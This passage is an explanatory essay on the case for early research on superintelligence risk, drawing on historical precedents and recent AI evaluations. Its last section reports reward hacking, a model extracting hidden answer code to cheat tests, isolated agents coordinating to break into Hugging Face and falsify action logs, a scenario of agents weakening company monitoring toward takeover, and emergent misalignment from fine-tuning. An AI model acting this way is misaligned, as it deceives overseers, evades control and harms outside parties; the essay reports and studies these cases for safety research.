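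The estimates were too far apart to settle the question. Multiplying the lowest answers for the first model's three ratios gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be neglecting the possibility of an early arrival. He also assumed that safety work was valuable, so the models don't show whether anyone should do it. He suggested that people might avoid preparing for AI to arrive soon if the chance is only, say, 1%, because the work will probably look like a waste of time afterwards even if it was the right choice.

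Funders face a similar choice, because they can invest money they don't spend. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a funder who divides spending between safety research and influence over developers. They concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. The highest rate applied if AGI was likely around 2030 and safety was hard. Compared with steadily spending 4% a year, the best schedule raised the probability of success by 39% in one scenario, but by less than 2% if safety was hard and AGI was likely around 2050. Cook and Corlouer stressed that these results rest on their own guesses about growth and diminishing returns. They also counted the FTX Foundation among the major funders, less than three weeks before the company behind it went bankrupt.

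### The case for beginning without a design

The fable that opens Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* illustrates the lead-time argument and its main weakness. A flock of sparrows wants an owl to help them build nests and watch for cats. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Another replies that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. Most of the flock flies off to search. The few who stay behind keep trying to work out how to tame an owl because the others could return with an egg at any time, but they find it difficult without an owl to practise on.

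Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conceded in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that most alignment research was "difficult if not impossible" to begin without working designs for advanced AI systems. They proposed starting with problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would raise, such as how to design a system that doesn't resist correction. They also required each problem to allow immediate progress, receive little attention from others and help with alignment in particular.

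Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an example of theory that came before a practical system. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because no move follows inevitably from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine searches a tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but the description showed what a practical program had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to develop similar theory for alignment.

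They also disagreed with people who expected to leave the research to future AI systems, arguing that some of it has to be done before those systems exist. A capable system could probably improve computer vision safely even if its own vision was poor, but a system with reasons to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to design systems that don't deceive.

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that early work might be irrelevant, but judged that making no preparations was a substantially greater risk. They gave no estimate of r to support this, and their chess example shows only that early theory can help. Their institute, MIRI, also planned to pursue a second research agenda in parallel, according to a July 2016 update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

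### Making something safe before it exists

Yann LeCun thinks this kind of research starts too soon. He has compared worrying about AI safety now to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, according to an unsigned draft titled *Why should we prepare for human-level AI technology now rather than decades*. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

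Ng's comparison assumes that people would need little time to prepare. A Martian population would grow visibly for decades, and people could respond once it became a problem. Anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and visibly can reasonably wait for the same reason, but that reason doesn't apply to anyone who thinks it might arrive suddenly.

LeCun's comparison is a stronger objection, because nobody could have tested a turbojet in 1920. An engineer could have studied how metals weaken under heat, which later mattered for jet engines, but might not have known to choose that subject. Aviation also became safer partly because engineers learned from crashes. They can learn about AI in much the same way if people can recover from early failures, as Carlsmith thought fairly likely, but not if the first serious failure of a superintelligent system leaves no chance to recover.

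A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* made a more modest version of the objection. He doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before building advanced systems. He thought the two had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable. This is an argument for a low r, not a low p, and it was reasonable in 2014. It is much weaker now that researchers can experiment on AI systems that write software and carry out long tasks, though they still don't know how similar a superintelligent system would be to the ones they are testing.

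### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to give you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that, by expected value, you should hand it over. Critics say that the case for research on superintelligence has the same form, because high enough stakes make up for any probability, however small.

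Price accepted that his principle needs some protection against this and suggested relying on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He also argued that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that those probabilities are guesses. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt about God's existence. They also object that if we count everyone who might ever live, preventing extinction would always be everyone's top priority.

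One way to check is to leave future generations out of L. The $20 million programme broke even with a 0.1% risk, a $1 trillion loss and an r of 2%, and that loss didn't include any future lives. If a programme is worthwhile only when L includes trillions of people who may never exist, the critics are right to distrust it.

The same objection can be made about r. A programme that removes 1% of a 1% risk has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If it costs $20 million, a $2,000 donation funds one ten-thousandth of it and has about a one in 100 million chance of making the difference. That chance is tiny, like the one the mugger offers, but 10,000 such donations would fund the whole programme, whereas the mugger's promise would be no more plausible if 10,000 people paid him. People vote in national elections even though the chance that their own vote will decide the result may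 be similarly small.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments still face this problem if they leave out future lives. With billions of living people at risk, a 1% estimate could still seem to justify stopping AI development. But how much a halt would reduce the risk, r, depends on whether everyone obeys it, and a halt would cost far more than research. Both r and the cost need to be estimated even when the possible loss, L, is large.

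### Research that backfires

Early work can also make things worse. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that a better theory of reasoning might help people design intelligent systems in general, though they expected it to help alignment more. Christiano co-invented a method of training chatbots from human feedback, which makes models better at following instructions but also easier to sell. Early research may also lead people to believe they have solved a problem when they haven't, or commit the field to a mistaken view of the danger.

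In the formula, r is negative for research that increases the danger. If a project has a 10% chance of reducing the risk by 5% and a 5% chance of increasing it by 12%, r is 0.5% − 0.6%, or −0.1%. A larger L then makes the project more harmful, which reverses Price's principle. A funder therefore can't decide whether to support a project based only on how terrible extinction would be.

Warnings can also damage the field's reputation. Cotton-Barratt worried that if people preparing for superintelligence to arrive early sounded too confident, they would look silly when it didn't, and later warnings would be taken less seriously. Ord expects something like this in 2027, because many people have mistaken an illustrative scenario set in that year for a precise forecast. Funders can limit these risks by supporting several approaches, asking outsiders to look for harmful uses, and paying in stages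 so that they can stop, but these steps don't guarantee that r is positive.

### What has to be known already

Unpredictability alone is no reason to begin research. If we knew nothing about a danger, we couldn't rule it out, but we also wouldn't know what to study. The ignorance that prevents us from dismissing p would also push r towards zero. For example, nobody can prove that aliens won't invade, but we know nothing about them that could guide research on resisting them.

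Nobody can forecast the date of the next big earthquake, but engineers know that shaking brings down unreinforced brick walls, so they can strengthen buildings now. The case for early research on superintelligence also depends on knowing something about the danger that is likely to hold for many different designs, even if people are uncertain about when the systems will arrive and how hard it will be to control them.

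Soares and Fallenstein thought they had found such a feature, namely that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and resist changes to that goal, however engineers build the system. If so, research on those tendencies could be useful whether AI arrives in ten years or a hundred. Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, doubted that systems with many different goals would seek power. If he is right, both p and r are lower, because research on preventing such behaviour would have little to prevent.

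Unpredictability supports starting research now if the danger isn't negligible, the work might take longer than the time left, it is more likely to help than to do harm, and it would be more useful now than later, when people know more. Uncertainty by itself makes only the second condition easier to meet. Judging the others requires evidence about AI and about the particular project.

### Research and restrictions

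Governments can't always wait for that evidence either. If they act on limited evidence, they may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. The first International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, called this the "evidence dilemma". Research eases the dilemma because it costs less than a restriction and can produce the missing evidence.

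Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A duty to report serious AI accidents might qualify, since the reports would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligent system. A reader replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. A policy that is worthwhile when the risk is negligible may be far too weak for a 10% chance of catastrophe, so governments can use the rule to decide where to begin, but not to judge whether they have done enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that if they believed a forecast of genuine human-level AI by 2040, they would want its safe arrival to be a global priority. Their opposition to restrictions therefore depends partly on how soon they expect such systems.

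Another response is to decide now what to do if the danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or government promises to have certain protections in place if an AI model shows a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, its developer would not release it until it had reliable ways to prevent that use. People who disagree about p can accept the same promise, because it requires little unless the condition is met. It also avoids what Nordmann called foreshortening the conditional, since nobody has to act as if the condition had already been met.

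Such a promise works only if someone can detect the ability in time, the protections already exist, and the developer keeps its word when doing so becomes expensive. The need for protections is itself a reason to start research early, because they have to be invented before a developer can use them.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception matters most in a close race, when developers have the least time to be careful. A law that bound every developer could remove this reason for breaking a promise, but lawmakers would have to justify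 it to everyone it restricts, which would require some of the evidence that is still missing.

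## Past research on dangers that did not yet exist

Soares and Fallenstein used chess to show that useful theory can come before a working machine. But chess programs were not dangerous, so closer precedents are cases in which people tried to prepare for a danger that did not exist yet. MIRI started looking for such cases to answer a sceptical question: even if AI is fairly likely to arrive later this century, how can anyone know what to do about it so far in advance? *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013) set out to investigate this question. MIRI later published two detailed case studies by Katja Grace, on nuclear weapons and genetic engineering.

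### Szilárd and the chain reaction

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd, then living in England, thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would keep doubling. After 80 doublings it would involve about half a kilogram of uranium. Szilárd applied for a patent in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear bomb exploded. He persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of a small chance of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

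Szilárd had very little evidence. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, until the end of 1938. The historian Alex Wellerstein analysed Szilárd's patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and concluded that it described neither a bomb nor really a reactor. In one example, carbon absorbs a pair of neutrons bound together and releases a single neutron. Beryllium then absorbs that neutron and releases another pair. Each step triggers only one more, so the reaction doesn't grow, and nobody had shown that such pairs existed. When a reader replied that Szilárd deserved more credit because Ernest Rutherford had suggested such particles in 1920, Wellerstein answered that it was odd to patent a process that depended on hypothetical particles. He thinks it was reasonable to dismiss Szilárd as something of a crank before 1939.

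Szilárd also tried to keep other physicists' work secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilárd's 1935 proposal that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction wouldn't work and that scientific secrecy was wrong. Szilárd complained that many people would consider action premature until it was too late.

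Szilard revived the plan when he heard about fission in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, at first rejected the idea but later agreed to delay publication, and physicists in Britain and Denmark were willing to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep the agreement, feared losing credit and funding, and had probably read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published the key result. In April they published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Weart judges that the campaign came very close to succeeding and then failed disastrously.

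Secrecy worked better the following year. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work, and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives Grace's more cautious finding that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. The report notes that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions.

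Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, because physicists' habit of reviewing papers before publication grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Popular accounts give more credit to the letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the letter led only to a modest committee, and that the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb. Szilárd's patent achieved almost nothing, but five years of thinking about chain reactions had prepared him to act within weeks of hearing about fission.

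### Asilomar

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined molecule into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist raised concerns. A year later, a new method let researchers combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists to suspend some of these experiments, and everyone complied. In February 1975 an international conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health required the researchers it funded to follow the rules.

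The scientists had no record of accidents with such organisms, so they argued from natural selection, imagined scenarios and what they knew of how microbes cause disease (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. This doesn't show that the scientists were foolish, since many of them may have thought disaster unlikely but still worth guarding against. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind. Scientists still disagree about whether the others should have known better.

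The pause delayed three types of experiment for about seven months. Researchers had been arriving from other fields without training in handling microbes, and the new rules required them to learn. This was the main benefit, and it did not depend on whether the feared danger was real.

It is unclear how much the rules would have helped if the danger had been real. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions would prevent half the illness if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation. One of the actual precautions, a strain of bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory, was also hardier than its designers believed.

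Asilomar is a poor precedent for preparing decades ahead, because the experiments that worried people were already possible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The organisers also excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that participants mainly considered the experiments they wanted to do. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's specific rules were a less important legacy than the idea that scientists should regulate themselves.

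### Post-quantum cryptography

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no existing computer can recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer recover them.

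Shor's method factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, successive powers of 2 are divided by 15, which leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half of four gives 2² = 4, and the numbers just below and above 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a few extra steps. For a 600-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find it efficiently.

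Cryptographers therefore knew which codes were in danger and how an attacker would break them, even though nobody had a quantum computer capable of doing it. They could look for codes based on other calculations and test them by trying to break them on ordinary computers. They held a conference on the subject in 2006, and in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for new standards. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery.

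### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca put the deadline into a simple formula. Data is in danger if:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years it takes to switch to new encryption, and z is how many years remain until someone has a machine that can break current encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. A message sent just before the switch, y years from now, must stay secret for another x years, so it will be exposed too early if z is less than x + y.

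The following examples count from the end of 2026. The values of x and y are only illustrations.

| Data | Years secret (x) | Years to switch (y) | x + y | Machine in 2030 (z = 4) | Machine in 2038 (z = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card details | 1 | 2 | 3 | Safe | Safe |
| Business plans | 5 | 5 | 10 | Exposed | Safe |
| Medical records | 25 | 10 | 35 | Exposed | Exposed |

Even if the hospital switched today, it would be too late to protect the records it had already sent, because they must stay secret for 25 years and the machine could arrive in 12. Switching can also take longer than planned. SC Media's *You need to prepare for post-quantum cryptography now. Here's why* reports that an earlier, simpler change of cryptographic methods was supposed to take five years but took about 12. If the company in the table took 12 years instead of five, any plans it sent after the seventh year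 would be exposed, even if the machine didn't arrive until 2038.

For digital signatures, which can prove that a software update is genuine, x is usually close to zero. Nobody can use a future machine to forge an update that people install today, so switching before the machine arrives is enough. The formula does not account for how likely it is that someone has recorded the encrypted data, or how much harm reading it would do.

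### The race in late 2026

The switch to post-quantum encryption is well under way but uneven. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum computers* (2026) reports that 73% of human traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses it. NIST will discourage the old methods after 2030 and prohibit them under its standards after 2035, according to the final roadmap described in Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). The most sensitive federal systems must protect the exchange of secret keys by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031. Past transitions took 10 to 20 years. One consultant quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* thinks several large organisations are doing more "quantum signalling" than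 actual work.

Nobody is known to have a quantum computer that can break today's codes. Some experts see a significant chance of one between 2029 and 2031, while many expect it later in the 2030s. In *Quantum Computing in November 2026*, Heffernan (2026), whose company makes post-quantum software, compares recent estimates of how large such a machine would need to be. IonQ estimated that 19,397 trapped-ion qubits could break a widely used type of key in about 26 days. The largest comparable machine he lists has 98 qubits. Google estimated that a faster attack would need just under 500,000 qubits of another kind, and IBM's machine of that kind has 120. These estimates have been falling, partly because of AI. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had redesigned a step of the attack to use 17 times fewer operations.

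AI may also have weakened the defence. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had developed an algorithm that lowered its long-term confidence in two major post-quantum standards. Two days later the US National Security Agency called discoveries by AI companies a significant threat and told operators of national security systems to speed up their transition. But the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency CISA saw no immediate or widespread threat. Early research can therefore produce a remedy in time but leave doubts about whether it will work.

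Even so, the early start has already helped, because organisations can switch to new codes only once those codes exist. NIST took eight years to get from its call for proposals to the first standards. If it had started in 2024, the same process would have ended in 2032, perhaps after the machine arrived. A consultant at Boston Consulting Group estimates that the remaining transition may cost an organisation the equivalent of 2.5–5% of its annual IT budget, spread over several years. This would be worth paying even if the machine came late, provided the organisation's data was valuable and had to stay secret for long enough.

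### Self-replicating nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that build objects molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If their number doubled every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that such machines could escape and consume the living world, an outcome known as "grey goo". Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but nobody had a design for an artificial version that could outcompete them.

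People proposed several ways to prevent the disaster. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, published guidelines in 2000 advising developers not to build machines that could replicate in the natural environment. That year, Robert Freitas calculated how fast such machines could consume the biosphere before their waste heat revealed them. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months, and faster ones would be easier to detect. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research.

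In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and recommended more research on whether existing nanoparticles were toxic. That year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators and that fixed factories would be safer and more efficient. Forty years after Drexler's warning, nobody has built such replicators or factories.

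The work itself probably cost little, since most of it was writing, meetings and calculations. The attention it drew away from other problems is harder to measure. Nordmann and Rip argued that ethicists who worried about futuristic nanotechnology were neglecting devices that patients already used. The warnings also damaged the field's public image. In 2003 the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children, and Drexler later regretted using the phrase "grey goo".

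Some of the ideas may still prove useful. A rule against replicators that can survive in the wild would help if anyone ever learned to build them, and developers would lose little by following it if fixed factories work better anyway. But no one has had a chance to test the rule, and a chemist in 1986 could not have done much more to make assemblers safe without knowing how one would work. Drexler's conditional claim could still be true even though the technology hasn't arrived, but the case shows that early research can start decades before anyone can use the results.

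### Which dangers could people study in advance?

Szilárd's work appears twice in this comparison because he knew much more in 1939 than in 1934.

| Case | What was missing | What people could test | Time before the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilárd, 1934 | A suitable nuclear reaction | Elements, one after another | 11 years |
| Szilárd, 1939 | A practical bomb design | How many neutrons fission releases | 6 years |
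| Asilomar, 1975 | Any evidence of harm | Ways to contain ordinary microbes | None, if the danger had been real |
| Post-quantum cryptography, 1994 | A large quantum computer | New codes, by trying to break them | At least 32 years |
| Nanotechnology, 1986 | A design for a replicator | Physical limits on its speed | At least 40 years |

Only the cryptographers could do most of the necessary work before the dangerous system existed. They were very uncertain about when a quantum computer would arrive, but they could prepare for it because they knew what it would be able to do. In 1934, Szilárd foresaw the consequences of a chain reaction remarkably well, but he did not know the mechanism, and he planned to begin his experiments with iridium, which would not have worked. Scientists at Asilomar could improve containment without knowing which organism was dangerous, but they couldn't tell how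 much containment was enough.

Shor proved that a sufficiently large quantum computer would break certain codes. Research on superintelligence has no equivalent result, and Thorstad and others dispute whether a superintelligent system would seek power at all. Cryptographers can also replace a vulnerable code without controlling the quantum computer, but alignment researchers have to make the dangerous system itself safe. The success of post-quantum cryptography therefore supports work on a precisely described AI failure more than work on superintelligence in general.

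### Remembered cases

Szilárd and Asilomar come up in discussions of AI because they are famous, and famous cases are a misleading sample. JonahS and Muehlhauser listed possible cases, and the researcher Carl Shulman warned in a comment on JonahS's post that many of them were known because they were prescient or influential. Shulman said this made the ratio of successes to failures "almost meaningless", but thought differences between the successes and the failures might still be informative.

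Early warnings can look more accurate than they were if historians mostly remember the ones that proved right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 early warnings turn out to be right, and historians remember 40 of those 50 but only 19 of the 950 that were wrong. Among the remembered warnings, 40 of 59, or 68%, were right, although the true rate is 5%. Retelling each case can add further bias. In Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the historian Luis Campos calls Asilomar a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways. Wellerstein likewise thinks popular histories make Szilárd look more visionary by leaving out his mistakes.

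If people prevent a disaster completely, the warning may later look like a false alarm, which can discourage early action on other dangers. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle dates after 1999. Because few serious failures followed, people still argue about how much of that work was necessary.

The closest thing to a systematic sample is AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, looking for efforts to prevent a severe and complex problem decades ahead. The efforts also had to have been made without broad scientific concern, similar past problems or feedback on whether the work was succeeding. He found no clear example, though six cases seemed worth studying further. On a scale from 0 to 10, Szilárd scored 7.24, a project to develop post-quantum software 6.80 and Asilomar 5.70, but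 these ratings were very uncertain. The leads came from internet searches, friends and colleagues, and people who answered an offer of a reward, so the sample is biased towards cases that somebody remembered.

Early warnings about antibiotic resistance scored highest among the new cases, at 7.11. AI Impacts said that Alexander Fleming gave his 1945 warning more than 20 years before anyone documented penicillin-resistant bacteria. But scientists had reported resistant bacteria by 1942, so the problem had already begun to appear when Fleming warned about it.

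The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examined how often private actors have organised themselves to limit a technology's dangers. It found only six cases that somewhat resembled AI development, including Szilárd's campaign and Asilomar. Such efforts seemed more likely when the field was small, respected scientists supported them and the danger was easy to see. Nuclear physics in 1939 was a far smaller field than AI development is now.

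The main difference between the cases in the AI Impacts survey and work on AI risk was that people in the surveyed cases got more feedback. Even the Swiss, who fortified the Alps against an invasion that never came, could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked. AI Impacts suggested that feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case AI researchers will get some too, or that AI may be an unusual danger that people have to handle correctly the first time. The history of cryptography supports the first explanation for research, since cryptographers learned a great deal from failed codes before any quantum computer could do harm. It is less reassuring about deployment, because organisations can't recover secrets that an attacker has already recorded.

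## What AI systems have shown about early predictions

The first people to predict how superintelligent systems would behave had nothing similar to observe. Developers have since built systems that write software and work unsupervised for hours, so we can compare some of the early predictions with what those systems do.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom expected

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a harmless goal could make a machine dangerous. He predicted that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would "try to prevent themselves from being harmed" and would acquire resources. He called these behaviours "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

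Omohundro illustrates the reasoning on his website, Self-Aware Systems, with a machine whose goal is to play good chess. If more resources would help, the machine should try to get them. It should also resist any change to its goal that would lead to less chess, and make copies of itself if that would lead to more. All of this follows from the goal of playing chess, without any craving for power or fear of death.

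In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalised the idea. He argued that some intermediate aims would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so were "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This became known as the instrumental convergence thesis, and Bostrom used it two years later in *Superintelligence*.

Omohundro's wording makes his prediction hard to test. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) took him to mean that we should fear even simple chess programs. If he meant that, he was wrong, since chess programs beat every grandmaster without trying to seize more computers. If chess programs aren't what he meant by "sufficiently advanced", his prediction could still be true, but we don't know which systems it covers. Even if a chatbot lets people switch it off, a defender can always say that its developers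 counteracted the drive for self-preservation.

### Systems that exploit their scoring

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made a prediction that is easier to check. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then at Google, and Christiano was a co-author. The paper described "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess "might simply close its eyes rather than ever cleaning anything up". The paper said the problem was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity", because a complicated system has more bugs and a capable agent has more ways to find them. It also warned that an agent might tamper with whatever computes its score.

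Amodei and colleagues predicted that a pattern already seen in existing systems would continue in more capable ones. Game-playing systems had won by exploiting glitches, and an evolutionary program meant to design a clock circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The researchers deliberately avoided scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

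A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed how far the pattern had gone. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

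| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement. METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

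This fits the 2016 prediction well, but it doesn't establish that cheating rises steadily with ability. The rate also depends on how the tasks are worded, and METR can count only the cheating it detects. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested setting traps, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would not exploit. They warned that a capable system might "see through" a trap and avoid it while misbehaving elsewhere. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, which is one thing a system would have to do to see through a trap.

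METR found the overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models might have learned to hide it. These reactions are consistent, and evidence can still count against the worry, as long as METR really is less worried when it sees overt cheating. Someone who became more worried about hidden aims whether or not a model cheated would be breaking the rules of probability, because the two possible results of a test can't both make the same claim more likely.

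### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

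Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. They looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the log of their actions. All the cases the researchers found were small tests.

Amodei and colleagues had predicted this kind of behaviour, though not on this scale. Omohundro's reasoning also partly fits. The agents collected passwords, tools and access to other computers because these were useful, and nobody had given them the goal of gaining power.

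Omohundro's prediction about self-protection fits the agents' behavior less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk, and several ended their runs early to give the others information. This could still fit his prediction if the agents wanted the group to succeed, because self-protection is only a means to an end. But Omohundro's chess machine has a goal of its own to protect, and many of these agents helped others when it did nothing for their own tasks. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they helped.

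Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had wrongly expected a few agents that had broken out separately and wanted to steal the answers. She now thinks that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like" more than half the way to an AI takeover. She wrote that agents might be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months of the incident. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control how it develops AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

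This is another chain of conditions, and the incident provides direct evidence only for its beginning. "More than half the way" is an impression, not a probability. One reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. Omohundro's argument was also about useful means, although the reader's explanation sounds less alarming. The two interpretations differ mainly over whether agents would go much further for a larger or longer-lasting goal, which the investigators did not examine.

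The investigators also could not query the unreleased research model that most of the agents ran on. They had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and that model had taken part in the incident. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule that out.

### A failure that nobody had listed

Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a relatively small set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models began to give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as teaching material.

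The effect therefore depended partly on the code's apparent purpose, perhaps because a helper who secretly supplies faulty code is likely to be untrustworthy in other ways. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

None of the early predictions described emergent misalignment. Omohundro was concerned with what a system would do to achieve its goal, and Amodei and colleagues were concerned with scores that measure the intended goal badly. The closest problem on their list was poor behaviour in situations unlike those in training, but their example was a robot that uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls the finding "a surprising observation".

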